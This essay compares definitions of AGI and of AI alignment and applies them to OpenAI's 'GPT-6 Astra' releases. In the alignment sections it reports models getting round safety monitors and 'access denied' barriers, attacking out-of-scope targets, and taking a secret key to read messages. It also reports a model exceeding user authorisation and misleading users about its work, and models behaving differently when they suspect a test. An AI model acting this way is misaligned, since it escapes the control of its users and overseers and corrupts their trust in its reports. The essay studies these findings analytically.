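- **Σ** means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **Υ(π)** is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with program lengths far shorter than real ones. We can compare a chess program with a simple program that learns by trial and error:

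| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press whichever button is lit | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Press left and right in turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1 × 1/1024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/8, which is 0.25. The learner is therefore 256 times as intelligent by this measure, although it would lose every game of chess.

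Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, rating it below a very basic learning program. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They share Ben's view of intelligence rather than Ana's.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Another formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection seems reasonable if we care about how an agent copes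 with the real world, where many problems aren't simple.

The weights also depend on the programming language we use to describe the environments. In a language with chess built in, one bit might be enough to describe the game. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and the chess program would score 0.5 to the learner's 0.25. Legg and Hutter answer that changing languages can add only a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable language, but someone still has to decide which languages are reasonable.

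Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from the formula isn't straightforward. Legg and Hutter had already said that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to defining a random sequence as one with no pattern. We can check a sequence for many patterns but never for all of them. If we defined "random" as "passes these ten checks", someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes all ten.

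This avoids the trouble with operational definitions, because we can ask whether a test is a good guide to Υ. It also means the formula can't settle disputes about complicated systems. Legg and Hutter weren't even sure people would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

### Learning and level

Other researchers have proposed definitions that are easier to apply. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both reach grandmaster standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a hundred million. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent, even though they now play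 equally well.

Chollet designed puzzles to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Because the rules are new, remembering old answers should help little.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) gives a reason to prefer this kind of test. We don't consider adults unintelligent because they can't answer questions about a subject they have never studied. We can't tell from an AI system's score whether it failed because it lacks the ability or because its training didn't cover the material, or whether it passed because it had already seen the answers.

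*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates systems separately on breadth, the range of tasks they can do, and depth, how well they do them. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an "expert" one does at least as well as 90% of them, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Ana and Ben could both accept this scheme, since the chess program is superhuman in depth but can do only one task. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI".

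Separating capability from generality helps explain some of the confusion about AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that we got AGI "when we started to have language". In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

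### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. To make this measurable, they borrowed a theory that psychologists developed from over a century of research on mental tests. It divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten, gave each a maximum of 10%, and graded two of OpenAI's models:

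| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

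GPT-5's scores have been called "jagged" because it got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and recalling a story after a delay.

An AGI score depends on how its parts are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric average, which multiplies them, so low scores reduce the total more. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and none in culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but its geometric average is only 6.3, even with the zero replaced by a very small positive number. Without such an adjustment, multiplying GPT-5's ten scores would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

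Neither method is correct for every purpose. If we want to know how many kinds of question a model can answer, adding the scores seems fairer. If we want to use it for a job that requires all ten abilities, a zero in one may make it unsuitable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one option, and that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

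### Paid work and inner workings

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that this definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If a government started paying people to look after their elderly parents, that care would become economically valuable work, and an unchanged system could stop counting as AGI because it couldn't provide it.

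OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools.

All of these definitions concern what a system can do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that such definitions give engineers no guidance on what to build. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as people do, from human-like intelligence, which works in a similar way to people's. A system could have either without the other. They define what they call "True Intelligence" by features of a system's design, such as combining information from several senses and revising what it knows without retraining.

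They admit that this definition is a stipulation and that the word "true" implies that other systems are inferior. That makes it a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, though they are unusually open about it. They also suggest that rival definitions may answer different questions that people ask using the same word. If so, a researcher who wants to understand the mind and a manager who wants the accounts done may both have good definitions and no real disagreement.

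### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

The AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World reported that Brockman had put himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Huang had told an interviewer that AGI already existed, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. By that definition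 AGI existed before Astra, so in September Huang was either using the word differently or announcing something that had already happened.

Since the two executives hadn't chosen a test, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against many tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's game, mental tests designed for people, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which checks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra had done well on several kinds of task, but nobody had directly tested it on others. The only evidence the Society could cite for Turing's game, for example, came from earlier GPT models.

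The strongest new evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which continues Chollet's work. A player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, as real tasks do.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person in ARC Prize's comparison group.

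People who quote different scores for Astra may be using the name for different things, either the model by itself or the model with software that helps it. The standard set-up is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model, and the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do when it doesn't lose track of its work, so it would be a mistake to argue about which score is the real one.

ARC Prize said Astra represented meaningful progress, but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had previously warned that even a perfect score on these games wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said the games measure only one part of intelligence, roughly how well someone adapts to something new. He told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

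Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, answered Huang with a test of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would count success at eight as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus was also one of the many co-authors of the ten-ability definition. At a Royal Society talk in October 2025, he had questioned whether AGI was the right goal, since a specialised system such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, can be more useful.

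Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first.

Within days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra helped to check it. The proof may be evidence about what AI can do, but it doesn't answer Goertzel, because it can't show that Astra is creative.

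### Scoring the definitions

In a June 2026 preprint, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones tried to judge the definitions themselves. He sorted them into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, economic value, levels of breadth and depth, human mental tests, and efficiency at learning. He added a sixth position, which rejects the search for a single definition.

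He marked an example from each family as high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Does it provide a clear test?
2. Does it require breadth?
3. Does it say whether a system must set its own goals?
4. Does it say whom to compare the system with?
5. Does the standard stay the same over time?

The definitions based on mental tests and on learning did best, each with three high marks and two partial ones. The performance definition got one partial mark and four low ones.

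He then considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance definition could support this claim. The definitions based on mental tests, learning and levels did not, and the economic definition could not settle the question without evidence about how much work AI had taken over.

His most useful point is about the phrase "a well-educated adult". Outperforming such a person on many tasks is much easier than matching them on every broad ability. The claim requires only the easier standard, but it sounds as if the harder one had been met. The developer's two-clause definition of "aligned" has a similar problem, because people can satisfy one standard and then draw conclusions that depend on the other.

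The marks themselves are less convincing. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, the questions and the claim, and did all the scoring. He acknowledges this and asks others to repeat the exercise. The performance definition he scored is also his own reconstruction of a common view, so its poor marks may be weak evidence against any definition that someone has carefully defended. His evidence about AI dates from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry he cites solved 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles, so Astra's results could change his verdict on the learning definition.

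### Clear from far away

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) thinks that most claims about AGI are too vague to be true or false. "This system is AGI" has no definite meaning, in his view, until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how success is measured, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. For example, if AGI requires success on 99% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 99%, it no longer qualifies once a few tasks it passes are replaced with ones it fails.

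His list is good, but people often manage without such details. We can call Kilimanjaro tall without saying what we are comparing it with, and nobody complains that the claim is undefined, because Kilimanjaro is tall by any standard we might have in mind.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague target can be clear from far away, and that people begin to dispute it only as they approach. Two drivers in Edinburgh can agree that London is to the south without deciding whether it begins at the ring road or Charing Cross. That question comes up only when one of them says, in the suburbs, that they have arrived.

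People in 1997 could agree that Deep Blue wasn't AGI without choosing a definition, because it failed all of them. Astra meets some definitions, fails or may fail others, and hasn't been tested against the rest. The term "AGI" may therefore have been useful for years and still be no help in describing Astra. Astra could also still be far from meeting every definition, because the gap between the least and most demanding ones may be very large.

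### Replacing "AGI" with numbered terms

People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can use Chalmers's method of banning the word and numbering its senses. Since "AGI-3" would look like the name of the games, we can call the senses G1 to G5.

| Term | What a system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for | It qualifies, as earlier models did |
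| G2 | Match at least half of skilled adults on most mental tasks | Strong in some areas, untested in others |
| G3 | Learn unfamiliar tasks with as little practice as people need | Strong on ARC-AGI-3 |
| G4 | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | No published score |
| G5 | Work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |

Distinguishing these definitions resolves some disagreements. Agüera y Arcas says that we have had AGI for years, while Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched every human mental ability. They may both be right, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about G1 and Walsh about something at least as demanding as G4. If Walsh found his eight-year-old's task, that would give Agüera y Arcas no reason to change his mind.

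Bach's complaint shows that G3 needs to be divided. Astra learned ARC Prize's games in few moves, but only after training on a vast amount of text. It is about as efficient as people or better if "practice" means moves in the new game, but far less efficient if "practice" includes everything the model read beforehand. Bach and an admirer of Astra can agree on both points.

The ten-ability score is harder to apply because Hendrycks and colleagues give figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so someone has to test Astra to find out whether it is G4.

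Hendrycks and colleagues also name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI as they define it. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new infectious disease, "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build better AI without human help, and "Replacement AI" could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. These names are more useful than G1 to G5 for many decisions. For example, a health ministry worried about engineered diseases can assess whether a system is Pandemic AI without deciding whether it is AGI.

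Other disagreements, such as one about learning on the job, remain after we ban the word. Suppose a company gives Astra the work of a new employee, with three months of meetings, corrections and unwritten rules. Will it be better at the job by the end, as a person would? GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage is a reason for doubt. Engineers can give a model its notes and old conversations each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that this is expensive and breaks down when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Optimists may expect better note-keeping to be enough. Astra did far better on the games when the software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that retaining earlier work matters a lot, although a game is much shorter than three months in an office.

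People can also agree about every benchmark result and disagree about **reliability over long tasks**. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its errors could do much better. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, so it still makes many errors. Testing it on week-long tasks would show whether it can recover from them over that length of time.

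The **effects on employment** are a further question that even G4 wouldn't answer. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation. A system that matched an adult on all ten abilities might cost more than the adult, and a much less capable one might replace thousands of people who do a single task all day. Brockman says new models went from being able to do about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. Even if he is right, an employer might cut jobs, or keep the same staff and expect them to get more done, as Goertzel now does. Economists can investigate which happens by tracking hiring, wages and output at firms that use such systems.

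Once people have separated these questions, they may still argue about which of the five senses deserves the name "AGI". That dispute would be about what the word ought to mean. They have a reason to care because the word carries prestige, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

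## Competing definitions of alignment

Alignment is a relation between two things, such as a picture and the edge of a door. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that a definition of AI alignment therefore has to specify both what people are trying to align and what it should match. Researchers have specified these differently, so they can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

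### Trying to do what the operator wants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one of the narrowest definitions. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this.

Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help a person, H. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to get what H wanted. Learning more about H would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one. On this definition, an aligned system can misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects and make moral mistakes.

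He left such mistakes out because he thought they were much less urgent than getting a system to try to help at all, and would probably take quite different techniques to fix. He accepted that a broader definition would be defensible and had no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment". But he thought researchers needed some name for the narrower problem, to separate it from problems like understanding what people want.

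Christiano also called his definition "extremely imprecise". We don't have a clear account of what it means for an AI system to try to do something, or know whether the idea fits current models at all. We can't assume that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, since evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but most people aren't trying to have as many as possible. He thought that "what H wants" was even harder to make precise. He expected a better concept to emerge only after researchers had made significant progress, much as Mill expected chemists to define chemistry after they had learned a great deal about it.

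### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), who works at DeepMind, compares six things a system could align with. He finds a problem with each of the first five:

1. **Instructions:** The system does what I tell it to do. But I may get exactly what I asked for and regret it, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program that engineers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race.
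2. **Expressed intentions:** The system does what I mean it to do. But I may mean to do something foolish or cruel.
3. **Revealed preferences:** The system does what my behaviour shows that I prefer. But people choose things that harm them, and some enjoy harming others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want very little.
4. **Informed preferences:** The system does what I would want if I were rational and well informed. But a rational and well-informed person may still want to hurt someone.
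5. **Interests:** The system does what is objectively best for me. But it might be in my interest to steal.
6. **Values:** The system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this.

Gabriel prefers the last option, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, a system could follow people's intentions except when this would harm someone else. But people disagree about morality, so someone has to choose the principles. Gabriel wants a fair way of choosing them that people with different beliefs could accept. He doesn't think researchers should try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines.

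Much of the apparent disagreement between Gabriel and Christiano about what "alignment" means is verbal. Christiano can agree that it would be terrible for an AI system to help someone commit murder, and add that preventing this is a different problem from the one he calls alignment.

They may have a real disagreement about whether engineers can work on the two problems separately. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first learn how to align a system with any values and choose the values later. Engineers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. This seems to suit a moral theory that tells us to maximise happiness, but it may be less suited to a theory of rights, which forbids some actions no matter how much good they would do. If so, the methods engineers choose now could limit which values they can give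 systems later. Whether they do depends on how the training methods work, not on what "alignment" means.

### Judging by results

Other definitions count a system as aligned if its deployment goes well. Jha and colleagues describe what they call "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Suppose a website recommends whatever people are most likely to click on, and its users become addicted or more hostile to their political opponents. The system is misaligned in this sense even if it does exactly what its designers intended.

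These definitions are attractive because people care about results. A patient given the wrong medicine by an AI system would take little comfort in knowing that the system was trying to help.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that outcomes alone don't show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention might have been just what people wanted at the time. If transformers later contributed to some disaster, a definition based purely on outcomes would imply that the system had been misaligned all along. Such a definition also leaves it unclear how many years we would have to wait before calling any system aligned.

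Großmann would rather follow the law of negligence, under which liability depends on what people could have known when they acted. Someone who defines alignment by results could accept much of this and count only the results the developer could have foreseen. The transformer's inventor would then be aligned, but the website might not be.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, consider four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another in certain ways, such as by manipulating users for the developer's benefit, or if it harms users or society without benefiting anyone. However, if strong privacy protections please users but leave the developer without a workable business, the system may be unprofitable and still aligned.

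### What OpenAI's alignment tests measure

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when it released the model, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) made the more modest claim that Astra was "better aligned" than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explained that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope (the actions its user has permitted).

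OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety report, describes the tests behind this claim. The next table gives the failure rates in four of them.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying a command that a safety monitor has blocked, or getting round the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
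| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task, when the task is extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended results in office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Other tests checked whether the models were honest about their work. In one, Sol misled users four times as often as Astra about what it had done in coding tasks.

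OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", and flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. OpenAI thinks misaligned behaviour in coding usually comes from eagerness to finish a task and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

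OpenAI scores responses to harmful requests in a different part of the report, under "safe completions". It also distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm.

Other people have used "aligned" more broadly. OpenAI's own 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an earlier language model, said that models weren't aligned with their users because they could be "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful" (quoted by Jha and colleagues). Gabriel and colleagues discuss an influential 2021 proposal that aligned assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Under that proposal, refusing to help a poisoner is part of being aligned.

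Even OpenAI doesn't keep strictly to the narrower use. Its description of Astra's alignment training includes teaching the model to respond well to people who show signs of mental health problems, although it reports its mental health tests elsewhere. To know what "better aligned" means, a reader therefore has to look at the tests as well as the section heading.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

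In late September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done.

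According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Staying within scope is a much narrower property than alignment in most of the senses above. A model could do only what its user had authorised and still help that user rob a bank. A model could also exceed its scope while trying to do what its user wants, if it wrongly assumes the user wouldn't mind. Christiano could call such a model aligned but mistaken. A model that knowingly misleads its user about what it has done is harder to excuse, since most users want to know.

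It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was less aligned overall than GPT-6 Astra. In the sense of "aligned" that Jha and colleagues call "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. People want a model to finish its work and to stay within its permissions, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at the first and worse at the second. To say which model was more aligned, we would have to decide how much each matters. OpenAI could decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra without answering that question, because it was enough to know that the model might take actions its users hadn't authorised and then fail to tell them.

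### One harmful instruction

An example illustrates how these definitions differ. Suppose the owner of a burglar alarm company gives a model a list of 400 elderly customers and tells it to email each of them about an invented burglary in their street, so that they will buy a more expensive alarm. The model writes convincing emails, sends them only to the people on the list, and tells the owner exactly what it has done. Sixty customers buy an alarm they don't need.

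| Definition | Is the model aligned? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's intent alignment | Yes, with the owner | It is trying to do what he wants |
| Gabriel's instructions | Yes | It did what he told it to do |
| Gabriel's expressed intentions | Yes | He meant what he said |
| Gabriel's revealed preferences | Probably | His behaviour suggests that he prefers sales to honesty |
| Gabriel's informed preferences | It depends | He might change his mind if he knew that the police would catch him |
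| Gabriel's interests | It depends | The fraud may or may not be good for him, and it is bad for his customers |
| Gabriel's values | No, by most societies' values | Most people think it is wrong to frighten customers with lies |
| Gabriel and colleagues' four parties | No | It favours the user at society's expense |
| Definitions by outcome | No | Sixty people wasted their money |
| OpenAI's tests for Astra | Probably no alignment failure | It stayed within scope and was honest with its user, so OpenAI would treat this as an unsafe completion |

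Some of these verdicts depend on details. If a spam filter had blocked every email, nobody would have lost money, and the model would no longer count as misaligned under a definition based only on actual results, even though it would have behaved the same way. Gabriel's wording also lets an individual define the values. If that individual is the owner, and he sees nothing wrong with fraud, the answer is "yes" even for the sixth target.

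Jha and colleagues discuss another sense of "aligned", which comes from researchers who worry that AI systems will take control from people. They define a misaligned system in this sense as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The literal definition covers the fraudulent emails, but the model is entirely under its owner's control, so it isn't what those researchers fear.

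If we ban the word "aligned", people who disagreed about whether the model was aligned may find they agree that it did what the owner wanted and that his customers suffered as a result. These people may still disagree about whether a developer should sell a model that obeys instructions like the owner's, or about who should compensate the customers.

### What a definition settles

A definition of alignment can settle who counts as working on it. Suppose one researcher trains models to refuse requests from fraudsters and another studies how to choose moral principles fairly. Neither is working on alignment by Christiano's definition, but both are by the one Gabriel prefers. The choice of definition could affect who reviews their papers or gives them grants. Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences have separate tracks for different kinds of alignment research, each with its own reviewers.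 They cite a study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own group.

A definition can also settle what to call a test result. OpenAI may report its 0% rate of attacks on planted targets under "alignment" if it explains what the test involved.

A definition of alignment can't settle whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. When OpenAI tested Astra for attacks on targets outside the assigned task, it found none, but it warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets or took similar harmful actions in 60 of 499 runs. When the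 instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Astra often raised the possibility that the exercises were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. A model that behaves well only when it seems to be taking a test could get the same score as one that always behaves well. We could define "aligned" to exclude such a model, but we would still have to find out which kind we had. If a developer defined "aligned" by the tests and then assumed that an aligned model would be safe, it would repeat the mistake with the two clauses.

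A definition also can't settle whose wishes a system should serve. In Christiano's definition, H could be the alarm company's owner, one of his customers or a government. Replacing "H" with "society" would not settle the matter, because people in a society have competing interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a class of problems, using the economic theory of principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, who carry them out. Among other questions, it considers how people with competing interests set a system's objectives.

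Gabriel and colleagues think that the public should help to choose the principles through a fair process, perhaps democratic deliberation. Großmann replies that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That may still be progress, since people who disagree about taxes often accept the result of an election. But he also argues that AI systems can change the values people use to judge them. A system that gradually persuaded its users to like whatever it did would end up doing what they wanted.

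People can also disagree about which kind of alignment matters most. Jha and colleagues argue that this is partly a disagreement about facts. Almost nobody wants AI systems to take over, so in their view researchers who give priority to other problems must find a takeover implausible. That doesn't seem to follow. Two researchers might agree there is a 2% chance of a takeover but disagree about how much present harm to tolerate to reduce it. Or one might think they could do more good by working on something else.

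### Too narrow or too broad

Critics worry that narrow definitions of alignment make the problem look solved. Someone who reads that Astra is the world's most aligned model may assume it won't help a fraudster, although OpenAI's alignment tests mostly measure something else. Großmann adds that even perfectly aligned systems could do harm together. For instance, if every company had a model that faithfully pursued the company's profits, competition might lead to results that nobody wanted. Gabriel thinks a system could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best for people.

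A researcher could reply that nobody has to treat a solution to one problem as a solution to all of them. Christiano said openly that he was leaving out the question of what is right. OpenAI tests how Astra responds to harmful requests and publishes the results, even if it doesn't put them under "alignment". A narrow problem can also be essential, because it hardly matters whose values engineers choose if they can't get a system to try to do what anybody wants.

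This is a good defence of "intent alignment", because the name shows that something has been left out, but a weaker one of calling a product "aligned" in an announcement, where most readers will understand the word more broadly.

The opposite complaint is that broad definitions make progress impossible to measure. Großmann warns that if we call every bad result misalignment, the word will explain every failure and no test could show that a system is aligned. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to measure them. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, except criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people which criteria they had used in past choices.

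Under that proposal, researchers could make a broad target more measurable without abandoning it. Health is also a broad concept, but doctors can measure blood pressure and check whether a treatment lowers it. Likewise, even without a complete theory of human values, researchers can measure how often a model manipulates its users or helps fraudsters. Jha and colleagues recommend giving such measures their own names. Critics could then accept a result while questioning how much we can learn from it about the broader goal.

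Alignment can be hard to measure even under a narrow definition. Christiano's definition depends on what a system is trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. Even a seemingly well-defined task, such as removing bias from a language model, requires value judgements. Großmann describes researchers who removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

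Jha and colleagues also argue that no single ideal could include every kind of alignment, because a change that improves one kind may worsen another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but it may also be better at deceiving its supervisors. Such conflicts don't show that there is no single ideal. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage their kidneys, and both effects matter to their health. But a doctor wouldn't prescribe the drug just because a score combining the two effects had gone up. If OpenAI had given GPT-6.1 Astra a single alignment score, its gains in finishing tasks might have hidden its failures to stay within scope.

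## Goals and risk: arguments that depend on a definition

Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what an AI system is trying to do. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity depends on what goals a system could have and on what "intelligence" means.

### Two senses of "goal"

Dennett thought that once we know what a creature can do, there is no further question about its consciousness, and he held a similar view of goals. We take what he called the "intentional stance" when we treat something as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict, without knowing anything about its code, that it will save its queen. Dennett thought that anything we can reliably predict in this way really has the goals we attribute to it, whatever is going on inside it.

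In another sense, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and leads the system to choose actions that bring it about.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its website. For a year the agent has restarted servers when they crashed and deleted old files when disks filled up. The staff predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to keep the site running, so it has that goal in Dennett's sense. But its training may have given it only a few hundred separate habits, each triggered by a particular kind of alert. Or it may represent the site as running and search for actions that would make this true. These two agents would behave alike for the whole year, but we should expect different things from them in new situations:

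| New situation | Agent with habits | Agent that represents the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A fault unlike any it has met | Does nothing useful | Looks for a new remedy |
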